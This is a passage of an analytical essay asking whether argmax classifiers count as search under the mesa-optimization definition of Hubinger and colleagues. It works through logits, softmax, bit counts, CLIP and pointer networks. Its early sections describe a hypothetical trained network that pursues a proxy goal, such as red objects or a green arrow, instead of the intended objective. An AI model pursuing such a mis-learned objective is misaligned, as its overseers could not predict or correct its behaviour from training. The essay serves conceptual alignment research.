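# Does Every Argmax Classifier Count as Generate-and-Evaluate Search?

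## The definition of search and how a classifier works

In artificial intelligence, search means finding a good option by producing several and comparing them. A traditional chess program, for example, lists its available moves, works out the positions they lead to, scores those positions and plays the move with the best score. A programmer wrote each of these steps, so anyone with the code can check that they are there. Neural networks are harder to check. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by (the weights) are not written by a programmer but adjusted little by little by a training procedure until the outputs are good. Researchers have to find out after training whether the network searches, and to do that they need to know what would count as search.

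Under the usual definition, which this report calls the generate-and-evaluate definition, a system searches if it produces candidates, scores them and selects by score. A candidate is any option that the system may select, such as a move, a plan or a label. The definition fits the chess program well. It also seems to fit a classifier, a system that assigns an input to one of a set of classes, because a typical neural classifier computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score. Yet the people who use the definition deny that classifiers search, so either they rely on a condition that the definition leaves out, or classifiers do search.

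### The 2019 definition and the bottle cap

The best-known definition comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). It counts a system as an optimizer if the system is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function, and if that function is "explicitly represented within the system". An objective function is a rule that gives each option a number, with higher numbers being better. The elements may be outputs, policies, plans, strategies "or similar", which is a broad list. The paper uses "search" and "optimization" more or less interchangeably. Learning algorithms meet its definition because they search through possible settings of a network's weights, and planning algorithms meet it because they search through possible plans.

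Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by the algorithm it runs internally, so input-output behaviour does not determine whether a system is one. Their example is a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in the bottle but runs no algorithm. The optimizer is the person who went through possible designs and chose this one.

The bottle cap example comes from a 2018 blog post, *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, by Daniel Filan, who credits it to Abram Demski. Filan was arguing against behavioural definitions, on which a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were missing or acted randomly. A screwed-on lid passes that test. Filan admitted that the lid is not a compelling case, because a defender can reply that "rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of it than "optimizer". So he added his liver, which no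 one can describe simply. Without a working liver he would be dead and earning nothing, and given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do that would make him richer. Yet it seems wrong to say that the liver optimizes his bank balance. In a follow-up, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argued that some real optimizers fail the same test, because a system may be optimizing for a result that would have happened anyway.

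Filan wanted a structural definition so that one could read an algorithm and tell whether it optimizes before running it, since running a dangerous optimizer to find out defeats the purpose. His counterexamples do not supply such a definition, and in a later review of his own post he wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had developed one. Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledge that there is "no general and precise definition of 'optimizer'". *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a later post that uses their wording, calls the question of whether a given network meets their definition "very hard to answer for most networks". The 2019 sentence is therefore a working definition, and it would be unfair to fault it for being unclear about borderline cases. Misclassifying one of the most ordinary kinds of network would be a more serious problem.

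### Why the inside matters

Training is itself a search, run by what Hubinger and colleagues call the base optimizer. This is usually gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in whichever direction improves the network's results on a criterion called the base objective. If the trained network also runs a search whenever someone uses it, they call it a mesa-optimizer (*mesa*, "below", is their Greek opposite of *meta*, "above"), and the criterion by which it selects its outputs is its mesa-objective. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network and the algorithm it implements, not to a second agent inside it.

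A programmer specifies the base objective, but nobody specifies the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion happened to produce good results during training. The two can differ. For example, suppose a network receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in the training mazes is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red then earn the same rewards. In new mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the network may go to the doors, or it may navigate skilfully to the red objects even though the base objective rewards only reaching doors.

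Watching the network in the original mazes could not have revealed which of the two objectives it had. Evan Hubinger, the paper's first author, made this point in a 2021 interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP. In his version, every small training maze has a green arrow at the exit, and the network is then put in larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. A network might fail in the larger mazes because it cannot solve them, but he worries about one that can solve them and heads for the arrow instead of the exit. Since both possible objectives fit the training behaviour, he argued, one has to ask what sort of internal machinery training tends to produce, and answering that requires a definition of the machinery.

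He also explained why we should look for search in particular. When a model selects from a large space of options by some criterion, that criterion "has become an objective of sorts", because each output results from a great deal of selection. The outcome then depends on whether the criterion is one we like. The whole safety argument depends on the step from "selects by a criterion" to "has an objective". That step is plausible for a system that compares thousands of plans, but it is less clear how far it holds when the criterion ranks ten labels.

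When would training favour a network that searches? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose that a task comes in N different situations, each of which needs its own policy (a rule for choosing actions), and that training has P bits of optimization to spend, one bit being enough to halve the set of policies still in the running. Building a network that can do x bits of search on its own costs f(x) of that budget. Training has to spread the remainder over all N situations, while the network can put its full x bits into whichever situation it meets. Each situation therefore receives

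(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. One more bit of internal search pays as long as it costs training fewer than N bits, so the more varied the task, the stronger the pull towards a mesa-optimizer. The authors add a second consideration, which is length. Writing down every turn of one long maze takes more space than writing down a general method for solving mazes, so a training procedure that prefers compact solutions may land on the method.

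The model rests on simplifications that its authors call questionable. The important part for the definition is its contrast between a network that searches and one that only carries heuristics, rules of thumb that training fixed in advance. That contrast distinguishes nothing unless some networks only carry heuristics. In 2021, Hubinger said he had "no idea" how often trained networks were mesa-optimizers, but guessed that most systems of the time were not. His example was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a relatively professional level. It looked as if it was trying to win, but he suspected that it was mostly a collection of heuristics inside.

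### Plans and predicted outcomes

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define search more narrowly in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They cite the 2019 paper and give mesa-optimizers as a reason the topic matters. They define a plan as a sequence of actions, perhaps abstract ones, that an agent intends to take. A search algorithm "considers many plans, evaluates them according to their predicted outcomes", and picks the best one.

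Like the 2019 definition, the newer one describes a system that scores options and chooses among them. But the options must now be plans, and there must be many of them, whereas Hubinger and colleagues also allowed bare outputs. The scoring is also narrower, because evaluating a plan by its predicted outcome requires some way of working out what would happen if the system carried it out. The 2019 definition does not require this. The newer definition is looser in one respect, since it does not require an explicitly represented objective function.

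If plans are distinct from search, a network can also have a plan without searching. It might arrive at a sequence of moves by habit and then follow it without comparing it with any alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues allow for this possibility. They claim conclusive evidence that their network represents a plan, but accept that heuristics might still explain what looked like search.

Brief statements of the idea tend to omit the extra conditions. The slides for a later talk by the same group, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, describe "Search / Optimization" as an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the best "according to an evaluation criteria", with no mention of predicted outcomes. The wording of a slide shouldn't be given much weight, but the three steps that remain are the ones most readers remember, and the same slides call the Sokoban network a "concrete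 example of a mesa-optimizer".

### From image to label

An image classifier takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the amounts of red, green and blue. The first layer of the network multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the products in various combinations and passes the sums through a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each later layer does the same to the output of the layer before it, and the result is a list of internal features, h. In a well-trained network, these features carry information that helps distinguish the classes, such as the presence of fur or the shape of an ear.

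The last layer turns features into scores. For each class k the network has a list of weights wₖ, as long as h, and a single constant bₖ. It multiplies each feature by the matching weight and adds everything up:

zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

The result zₖ is the logit for class k, the raw score before normalisation. A classifier with ten classes has ten lists of weights and computes ten logits. In practice the lists are the rows of a single matrix, so one matrix multiplication computes all ten logits.

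Logits can be any size and may be negative. To turn them into something that looks like probabilities, the classifier applies the softmax function, which raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a classifier with three classes produces logits of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and −1 for "fox". The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to 10.48, so the softmax values are roughly 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 (these sum to 1.01 because of rounding). The final operation, argmax, returns the class with the highest value, which is "cat". The softmax values are all positive and in the same order as the logits, so argmax would return the same class from the logits directly, and a program that only needs the label can skip softmax.

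Softmax is useful in training, when the correct label for each image is known. The usual procedure adjusts the weights to raise the softmax value of that label, over a great many images. After training, the correct label is no longer available. The network computes its features and logits, and argmax picks the largest logit, all in one forward pass (a single run from input to output).

An argmax classifier can be very small. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, including a family trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Each network in this family has three matrices. The first maps each number into d hidden units, the second updates those units from step to step, and the third converts their final state into n logits, one for each position in the sequence. With 16 hidden units and sequences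 of ten numbers, the network has 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 weights. As in a photograph classifier whose classes are animals, each possible answer has a row of weights that produces its logit, and the network outputs the answer with the highest logit.

Hubinger and colleagues class image classifiers with the bottle cap. Training optimizes classifiers for low error, they write, but classifiers "are not, in general, themselves performing optimization". The qualifier "in general" leaves room for an unusual classifier that does run a search. *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*, a popular account of the idea on Astral Codex Ten, makes the same point about a network that tells dogs from cats. The network processes some features and returns a label, but it "is not an optimizer" because it does no planning and has no drives.

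However, the 2019 definition does not include planning or drives, and it accepts a search over mere outputs. The only support Hubinger and colleagues offer is the word "similarly", which links the classifier to the cap. The cap has no options and computes no scores, so it fails every part of the definition. A classifier with a thousand classes computes a thousand scores for every image and returns the class with the highest. If it also fails the definition, it must fail some particular clause, and Hubinger and colleagues do not say which.

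## The objection: a classifier also generates, scores and selects

The argument that classifiers meet the generate-and-evaluate definition takes four premises:

1. The classes are candidates.
2. When a network computes a logit for a class, it generates that candidate and evaluates it.
3. Argmax selects a candidate by its score.
4. Any system that generates candidates, evaluates them and selects by score is searching.

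If all four are true, every argmax classifier searches. "Search" is a technical term, so researchers may apply it this broadly, but it would then lose most of its usefulness. Researchers look for search because they expect a network that searches to have an objective, possibly the wrong one. If a network that distinguishes cats from dogs also searches, then finding search in some other network gives them little reason to worry about it. This is a triviality objection, the charge that a definition covers so much that we learn almost nothing when something meets it.

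Premise 4 is the definition, read as a sufficient condition. The wording of the 2019 paper supports Premise 1, because its list of things a system might search through begins with "possible outputs", and a label is a possible output. Hubinger gave an even looser list when he spoke to Filan (2021): "plans, strategies, policies, actions, whatever".

Premise 2 is less secure because of the word "generates". A chess program produces its list of moves by applying the rules to the current position, so the list changes every turn, whereas a classifier uses the same list of classes for every image. If generating a candidate means making something that was not there before, a classifier does not generate its candidates.

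But some descriptions of search require less than that. Abram Demski, whom Filan credited with the bottle cap example, responded to the 2019 paper in *Selection vs Control*, which divides what people call optimization into two clusters. A selection process can try any of its options and get feedback on each, and only its final output matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets one path through the world and has to steer as it goes. Demski takes the 2019 definition to cover only selection, which he describes as choosing between "explicitly given possibilities", and a classifier's classes are explicitly given. His most basic example is a filter that accepts some items and rejects others, though he adds that a filter can optimize only to a limited extent. He also mentions the extreme case in which evaluation is so easy that "you can check all of them, and output the maximum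 directly". That description fits classifiers exactly, although Demski was not discussing them there.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 post, leaves out generation and defines search as "a process that evaluates a number of candidates before returning the best one". This definition still excludes some algorithms. In the comments, the post's author gives the example of Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations. Given x + y = 3 and x − y = 1, one adds the equations to get 2x = 4, so x is 2 and y is 1. The method produces no other pair of numbers, so there are no candidates to compare. A classifier, by contrast, computes a score for every label, including the ones it doesn't return.

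### A three-class example

Suppose a classifier has two internal features and an image gives them the values 2 and 1, so h = (2, 1). The classes are cat, dog and bird, and the constants bₖ are all zero. The dog logit, for example, is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1.5 = 2.5.

| Class | Weights | Logit | Softmax value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.37 |
| Dog | (0.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 0.61 |
| Bird | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.02 |

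Argmax returns "dog". The classifier has three candidates, gives each a score and selects one by score, so each step of the definition has a counterpart here. We can also measure how much the selection achieved by comparing the output with a random choice, as Demski suggests for selection processes. The selected class has a logit of 2.5, while a class picked at random would have an average logit of about 1.17.

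An objective function only has to give each option a number to rank it by, and a classifier's logits are such numbers. Someone might object that a logit is not an evaluation in the ordinary sense, because "dog" is not a better thing to say than "cat" in the way one chess move is better than another. But the 2019 definition does not limit what the numbers measure.

### Redescribing any function as a search

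There is a quicker argument that classifiers search, but it proves too much. Take any function f and define a score for each possible output y:

s(x, y) = 1 if y = f(x), and 0 otherwise

If s scores f(x) at one and every other output at zero, computing f(x) is the same as taking the argmax of s. A machine that doubles numbers would then count as searching. Given 3, it "considers" every number, scores 6 at one and the rest at zero, and returns 6. This weak form of the triviality objection applies to everything that has an output.

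Hubinger and colleagues address nearly the same trick when they discuss the behavioural objective, the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimize. They write that arguably every system has one, including bricks and bottle caps. But for a system that isn't an optimizer, the behavioural objective may just assign 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to anything else. A bottle cap then perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, by definition and in every situation, which they conclude is neither interesting nor useful to know. For an objective to be a mesa-objective, by contrast, the algorithm must actively use it to produce the output.

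The weak form fails the same requirement, which is that the scores must exist physically in the system and cause the output. Nothing inside the doubling machine holds a 1 for the number 6 and a 0 for the number 7. The scores exist only in our description, and we had to know the answer before we could write them down.

The strong form of the objection still holds, because logits exist and cause the output. They are numbers in the computer's memory, and an experimenter can change them. If she raises only the cat logit in the example from 2 to 3, the classifier returns "cat", and if she raises only the bird logit to 3, it returns "bird". The losing classes' scores also matter, in the sense that a high enough score would have made one of those classes win.

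The physical requirement is still fairly easy to satisfy. An engineer could build a machine that doubles a number, writes a 1 next to the result and a 0 next to every other number up to a million, and then runs argmax over the list. Its scores exist and cause the output, but the machine had already computed the answer before it wrote any score. A very confident classifier looks similar. Its softmax values are close to 1 for one class and close to 0 for the rest, and one might suspect that the earlier layers had already determined the class. That suspicion probably explains much of the intuition that classifiers don't search. But it doesn't show which premise is false, because the definition doesn't specify how much of the computation must happen after the candidates appear.

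The strong form also makes search depend on details that hardly seem to matter. Suppose we remove "bird" from the example, so the classifier has two lists of weights and returns "dog" when the dog logit is higher than the cat logit. We could subtract the cat weights from the dog weights in advance and store only the difference, (−0.5, 1.5). The network then computes one number, 2 × (−0.5) + 1 × 1.5 = 0.5, and returns "dog" because the number is positive. The two versions give the same label for every image. But the original picks the higher of two scores, while the new version compares one number with a threshold, much like a thermostat. It seems to count as search only if a thermostat also counts as a search over "on" and "off".

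Defenders of a structural definition can accept this, since they already hold that two systems with the same behaviour may differ in whether they search. But in the maze examples, the structural difference was supposed to predict what would happen in new situations. Here it predicts nothing, because the two versions give the same output for every possible input. If adding or removing a subtraction can change whether a system searches, it is hard to see why anyone concerned with safety should look for search.

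### How close the literature comes

No published text appears to state the four-premise argument about argmax. The closest ones make only related points.

The clearest admission that the 2019 definition may cover too much is in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*. The paper says one could argue that sparse linear regression performs search according to an objective function, and that the attention layers of a transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) do too. It calls this an unhelpful way to think about transformers, but concedes that it "might technically fulfill the criterion".

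The regression example is ambiguous, because the authors don't specify whether they mean fitting the model or applying it. Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results, and the sparse version keeps most of the weights at zero. Fitting such a model is plainly a search, because the procedure looks for the weights that give the lowest error. If the authors mean fitting, the example is an ordinary optimizer and raises no difficulty. Applying the fitted model only computes a weighted sum, with no alternatives and no selection, so on that reading the example satisfies the definition less well than a classifier does.

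Attention is the better example. An attention layer scores many inputs and weights some more heavily than others, and the authors later describe it as reducing a large space of options to a much smaller one "according to some objective function". This is nearly the four-premise argument, applied to a component of a network instead of its output.

*Searching for Search*, a 2022 post written at the AI company Conjecture, discusses an image classifier as a problem for a different definition, from Alex Flint. He defined an optimizing system as a physical process in which part of the world moves predictably towards a small set of target states, from a wide range of starting points and despite disturbances. The post considers applying this definition to the computation inside a network. A classifier takes a huge variety of images, full of noise and irrelevant detail, and narrows them layer by layer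 to a probability distribution concentrated on one class. This process converges on a small target, but it does not seem to be what people who worry about mesa-optimization have in mind. The post then turns to the 2019 definition, which has the advantage that some things unambiguously satisfy it.

The narrowing argument and the argmax argument therefore rely on different facts about the same network. Narrowing happens across all the layers, as many possible images lead to one label, while the four premises concern only the last step, where the labels' scores are compared. Switching from Flint's definition to the 2019 one doesn't exclude the classifier, because it also meets the 2019 definition, though for a different reason.

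Matthew Barnett makes the most explicit remark about the max operation in the comments on his 2019 post *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*. He describes a simple feedforward network (one whose information flows only from input to output) that plays a game with chests and keys and has learned to go to the nearest key. Barnett says that the only selection takes place at the last stage, "when the max function is being applied over its output layer", although a casual observer might think that the network ranks its possible actions by how many keys they would bring. Everything before that stage is a simple heuristic: move towards a key if one is in sight, and otherwise follow the wall.

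Barnett accepts that the network selects by taking a maximum, but he still denies that it is an optimizer. He objects that the definition is too narrow, since he thinks it excludes both this network and human beings. The triviality objection starts from the same observation but is that the definition is too broad. If taking the maximum is a selection over scored actions, anyone who says the definition excludes the network has to explain why.

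Barnett might answer that the network has no explicitly represented objective function, which the 2019 definition requires and the generate-and-evaluate definition omits. When a commenter asked him whether an objective stored in the weights of a neural network would count, he said that "explicit" means one could "extract the information content easily". The last layer of a classifier meets that test fairly well, because anyone can print the weights in the three-class example and read off how each class gets its score. The features are much harder to interpret, so nobody can easily extract the whole rule from pixels to scores. Whether a classifier has an explicit objective therefore depends on where we say the evaluation begins, which the definition doesn't specify.

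Taufeeque and colleagues' definition withstands the objection better because it requires plans and predicted outcomes. An image classifier fits it only if one replaces "plans" with "labels" and drops the predictions. Barnett's key-collecting network comes closer to fitting. The definition lets a search compare partial plans, so someone might count a single move as a very short plan. Only the requirement for predicted outcomes would then exclude the network.

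### Is argmax part of the network?

A practical objection to premise 3 is that the network evaluates candidates but doesn't select one. It outputs a list of logits, and argmax is a separate line of code that a programmer may add afterwards or leave out. Language models, for instance, are classifiers whose classes are the possible next pieces of text, and users often have them draw the next piece at random in proportion to the softmax values instead of taking the argmax.

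Drawing a label at random according to the scores, instead of taking the highest, does little to answer the objection. With the softmax values in the example, a program that samples would return "dog" about 61% of the time, "cat" 37% and "bird" 2%. The scores still determine each candidate's chance of being chosen, so the program still selects by score, only less strictly. Similarly, a chess program that chose at random among its highest-rated moves would still be a search program.

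The location of the code is a poor reason too. A programmer could add argmax to the network as a final layer without changing any of its answers, and it would be odd if this turned a system that doesn't search into one that does. Training produced the logits while a person wrote the argmax, which may matter to whether the system is a mesa-optimizer, since a mesa-optimizer's search has to come out of training, but doesn't matter to whether the system searches. Hubinger and colleagues discuss TreeQN, an agent that runs a tree search because its designers built one in, and they call it an optimizer "by design".

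Many networks also select internally, before any outside code runs, and max-pooling is the plainest example. A max-pooling layer takes a small group of neighbouring activations and keeps only the largest, so 0.1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.7. Matoba (2023) reports that AlexNet, the image classifier that dominated a major competition in 2012, had max-pooling in more than half of its blocks. Max-pooling has become less central since then, and many later models have only one such layer. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied also uses it to pass information quickly across the board from one step to the next.

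Attention selects more softly. Alignment Research Center (2024) wrote out the steps of a small attention model whose task is to find the largest of k numbers. The model computes a k-by-k table of scores, one for each pair of input positions, then applies softmax to turn the scores into weights for mixing information from different positions. This scoring and weighting is finished before the output layer computes the logits. If the scores for three positions were 2, 2.5 and −1, attention would mix them in the proportions 0.37, 0.61 and 0.02, which is closer to a blend than a choice. If the scores were ten times as large, the middle position would get more than 99% of the weight.

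A network also doesn't need a special operation for selecting. The larger of two numbers a and b equals b + max(0, a − b), and ordinary layers routinely replace negative numbers with zero. The tiny networks in Alignment Research Center's AlgZoo collection have to learn comparisons of this kind. Given 3, 9 and 7, a network trained to find the second-largest number must produce its highest logit for the third position. The final argmax only picks the position with the highest logit, so any comparison of 3, 9 and 7 has to happen in the weights.

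In the Sokoban network, selection seems to work by competition. Slides by Taufeeque and colleagues describe groups of activations that represent different directions and inhibit one another until one "wins". When the researchers removed the connections between the directions, the network could no longer settle on a plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), on the same network, reports that the size of the activations determines which branch of a plan survives.

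So some neural networks do select. A classifier with no pooling or attention might still fall outside the definition because it selects nothing, but only if we don't count its argmax, and we have no good reason not to. The examples also add to the definition's problems, because if max-pooling counts as selecting a candidate by its score, AlexNet ran a great many searches on every photograph before it compared any labels.

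### Which premise each repair denies

Since premise 3 stands, a repair has to reject premise 2 or premise 4. One way to reject premise 2 is to require candidates that are not fixed in advance. A classifier then generates nothing, because its classes are fixed before it receives the image. Another way is to set conditions on evaluation that a logit does not meet, perhaps because each class has its own weights instead of a shared evaluator that can score any candidate, or because the network never computes what would follow from choosing a class.

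Premise 4 is false if search requires either many candidates or iteration. If it requires many candidates, a classifier may generate, evaluate and select, but doing so over a handful of options is not enough. Iteration means that the system uses its scores to decide what to try next.

Someone who denies premise 2 keeps the definition but claims that classifiers don't meet it. They must explain what "generate" and "evaluate" mean without choosing meanings just to exclude classifiers. Someone who denies premise 4 changes the definition, and must add a condition that excludes classifiers but not systems that everyone agrees are searching. Those who find neither reply convincing can accept that classifiers search a little, in line with the gradual view in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, or give up the definition.

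## Requiring many candidates, or candidates not fixed in advance

The simplest way to reject premise 4 is to say that ten labels are too few. Hubinger's reason for looking for search applied to models that select from a large space of options, so requiring a minimum number of candidates would connect the definition to the reason people care about search.

### Measuring selection in bits

*Searching for Search* contains a measure that could be used to set this minimum. By this measure, a process that finds a solution among 2^N candidates does N bits of optimization. Each bit halves the number of candidates left, so picking one of eight takes 3 bits. When the number of candidates is not a power of two, N is still its base-2 logarithm.

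| System | Candidates | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Person who imagines two plans and picks one | 2 | 1 |
| Classifier with ten classes | 10 | 3.3 |
| Planner that simulates 64 plans | 64 | 6 |
| Classifier with a thousand classes | 1,000 | 10 |
| Language model choosing its next token | 200,000 | 17.6 |
| Classifier with 8.6 million labels | 8,600,000 | 23 |

No minimum number of candidates separates the planners from the classifiers. For the planner that simulates 64 plans to count as search, the minimum must be 6 bits or lower, and the thousand-class classifier then counts too.

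The person in the first row is an even bigger problem for a minimum number of candidates. Suppose she has to get to another city, imagines driving and taking the train, works out which would get her there sooner, and picks that one. This is clearly search, but she considers only two options. A classifier needs at least two classes, so any minimum low enough to include her also includes every classifier.

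Drawing the planner's 64 plans from a much larger space does not by itself add to the 6 bits in the table, though a defender might argue that it does. If a plan consists of 20 moves in any of four directions, there are 4^20 plans, or about a trillion, and the planner narrows the choice by 40 bits only if it finds the best one. If it draws its 64 plans at random, the winner will typically be somewhere in the top 1/64 of all plans, which is still 6 bits. A planner that starts with good proposals will do better, but then most of the narrowing happened before it compared anything.

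*Searching for Search* describes narrowing of this kind in people. Master chess players remember a familiar group of pawns as one unit, so they have far fewer arrangements to think about. According to the post, the candidates also need not be solutions. A chess player may first search through threats, since any good plan has to deal with them, and only later look for moves. To count a network's candidates, we would have to know which of its internal objects are candidates, and researchers studying a trained planner are usually still trying to find that out.

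### Classifiers with very many classes

The last two rows of the table describe real systems. The tokenizer for OpenAI's open gpt-oss models splits text into tokens, the pieces that the models read and write. It has 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). An ordinary output layer computes a logit for each of them every time the model writes a token. In *FlashHead* (2026), Tranheden, Ahmed and colleagues call this layer the "classification head" and estimate that it holds 20% to 60% of the parameters in leading small language models.

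Extreme multilabel classifiers have even more classes. They pick the few relevant labels for a text out of hundreds of thousands or millions, for example to tag Wikipedia articles or to match search queries to advertisements. In *ELMO*, Zhang, Ullah and colleagues (2025) trained a model with three million labels and introduced a dataset with 8.6 million, the largest public one they knew of. These systems return several labels instead of one, but choosing just the top label out of 8.6 million already amounts to 23 bits.

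Some engineers already call this step a search. Shrivastava and Li (2014), in *Asymmetric LSH (ALSH) for Sublinear Time Maximum Inner Product Search (MIPS)*, studied how to find the vector in a large collection that has the highest inner product with a query vector. The inner product is the weighted sum wₖ · h that a classifier computes for each class. They write that predicting a class label "is basically an MIPS problem", and mention a task with 100,000 classes. In the three-class example from the previous section, the query is (2, 1), the collection is (1, 0), (0.5, 1.5) and (−1, 1), and the search returns (0.5, 1.5), the weights for "dog".

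*Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (2019) also reduces "maximum probability search" to maximum inner product search (MIPS), which works because softmax preserves the order of the scores. Loretz and Hochreiter (2026), in *Accelerating LLM Inference via Vector Index Based Output Embeddings*, call the selection of a language model's largest logits "exactly a MIPS problem".

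This usage undermines one easy reply to the triviality objection, that nobody would naturally describe argmax as a search. It doesn't show that classifiers search in the sense that matters for safety, because in work on databases "search" means finding an item in a collection, and looking up a phone number would qualify.

### Exponentially many candidates, only a few examined

Under a better version of the number condition, a system searches if the number of candidates grows exponentially with the size of the problem and the system examines only a few of them. A planner choosing among four directions, for example, has 4ⁿ possible sequences of n moves. Twelve moves give about 16.8 million sequences, more than the number of labels in Zhang and colleagues' largest dataset, and thirty give about 10^18. No system can examine that many, so a planner must ignore most of them.

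This handles the cases where a simple minimum failed. The traveller compares only two journeys, but each journey has many steps, and she could have put together a vast number of others. The planner's 64 plans likewise come from a space that quadruples with each move added to the plan, without requiring any more weights. An ordinary classifier's set of candidates can't grow this way, because each class needs its own row of weights. With 768 features per input, a network with three million labels needs about 2.3 billion weights in its last layer, and doubling the labels doubles that figure.

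Only the requirement that the set of candidates grow can exclude classifiers, because a classifier can easily examine just a few of its candidates. FlashHead, a method by Tranheden and colleagues, sorts the 128,256 tokens of the language model Llama 3.2 into 8,016 clusters of 16. For each new token, it first scores one representative vector per cluster. It then computes logits only for the 8,192 tokens in the best 512 clusters, about 6% of the vocabulary. The resulting top token matched the full layer's 100% of the time, after rounding, on one set of instructions and 97% of the time on a multilingual test.

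Loretz and Hochreiter's method looks even more like a search. They link each token's vector to its neighbours in a graph. Starting from a fixed entry point, the program moves towards vectors with higher inner products, first over a few long links and then over many short ones. At their main setting, it found at least 99% of the true top two tokens in every model they tested. The graph walk does generate and score candidates, but engineers added it after training to speed up a calculation, and it almost never changes which token the model chooses. Speeding up the output layer in this way does not give the model an objective worth worrying about if it had none before.

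Some classifiers also satisfy the growth condition. For example, an image tagger might decide separately whether each of 40 tags applies to a photograph, by computing 40 logits and keeping the tags with positive ones. There are 2^40 possible sets of tags, about a trillion, and each new tag doubles the number. If we score a set by adding up the logits of its tags, the tagger's output is the highest-scoring set. It therefore selects the best of a trillion candidates with 40 small calculations, but it would be absurd to say that it searched through sets of tags.

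The tagger meets the condition even though it never examines a set of tags. It scores tags one at a time, and the set is whatever remains at the end. A language model that always writes its highest-scoring token also meets the condition without comparing candidates. There are about 2^352 possible sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 201,088. The model computes about four million token logits to produce one of them, but it never compares that sequence with another. To exclude both systems, the condition must require a system to compare at least two of the exponentially many candidates.

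With that addition, only two candidates are required. The size of the space still matters, but only as a sign, sometimes a misleading one, that the candidates are made of parts that can be combined in many ways. For example, a robot whose only options are two doors might simulate going through each and choose the one that leads outside. It does what the traveller did, even though its options can't be combined to make more.

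Structural support vector machines, which Shrivastava and Li mention, are a grey area for the growth condition. In these models, a label can be a whole structure, such as the grammatical analysis of a sentence. Training repeatedly has to find the highest-scoring label for an example, and Shrivastava and Li note that the set of labels may be exponential in size, so finding that label may well take a real search. The growth condition handles this case well because it depends on how the labels are put together, whether or not anyone calls the model a classifier.

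### Labels supplied at run time

The other approach rejects premise 2 on the grounds that a classifier's candidates were fixed in advance, so it doesn't generate anything. "In advance" might mean before training ended, before the input arrived, or before the network started building anything. A system's candidates can be fixed in advance in one of these senses but not in another.

The weakest version requires only that the candidates not be fixed at training time. CLIP, an image model introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), satisfies it. During training, CLIP learned to predict whether an image and a piece of text belonged together. To use it as a classifier, a user supplies the class names. One part of the model turns each name into a vector, another turns the image into a vector, and the class whose vector best matches the image's is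 the output. A user could sort photographs into cats, dogs and birds, then into kinds of mushroom, without retraining the model.

CLIP is still a classifier, and its developers describe it as one. They call its prediction layer a multinomial logistic regression classifier, the standard name for a layer that computes a weighted sum for each class and applies softmax. The text encoder "generates the weights of a linear classifier" from the class names. CLIP therefore computes each class's row of weights from words, whereas training sets those rows directly in an ordinary classifier.

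In their tests, CLIP's developers computed these rows once for each set of classes and reused them for every image. Once the rows are computed, CLIP handles an image exactly as an ordinary classifier does. If run-time labels turned classification into search, CLIP would be searching on the first image, when it computed the rows, but not on later ones.

CLIP is also a problem for the growth condition. The number of possible class descriptions grows exponentially with their length, and CLIP compares only the few that someone has typed in. It therefore meets the amended condition, which requires examining at least two members of an exponentially large space. One could object that the user came up with the descriptions and CLIP only scored them, but this objection depends on who produced the candidates, which can't be determined from how many there are or when they became available.

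### Candidates that depend on the input

A stricter version requires the candidates to change with the input. Chess programs meet it and ordinary classifiers do not.

However, some networks that do little more than classify meet it too. Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015), in *Pointer Networks*, wanted networks that could solve problems whose answers are positions in the input, such as which of several points to visit next. An ordinary output layer has a fixed number of rows, so it can't handle seven points on one occasion and 500 on another. Their solution was to let the input items themselves be the candidates. The network computes a list of features eⱼ for each item j and keeps a list dᵢ that describes its state at output step i. The score of item j at that step is

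uⱼ = v · tanh(W₁eⱼ + W₂dᵢ)

where v, W₁ and W₂ hold learned weights and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Softmax then turns the scores into a distribution over the items. An input with seven items produces seven scores, and one with 500 items produces 500. The same weights score every item, so this is closer to a shared evaluator than an ordinary output layer is.

The networks could handle more candidates than any of their training examples contained. One task was to find the convex hull of a set of points, the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around them. Vinyals and colleagues trained a network on sets of 5 to 50 points. It gave the exact outline for 69.6% of sets of 50 points and only 1.3% of sets of 500, although its outlines for the sets of 500 covered 99.2% of the correct area.

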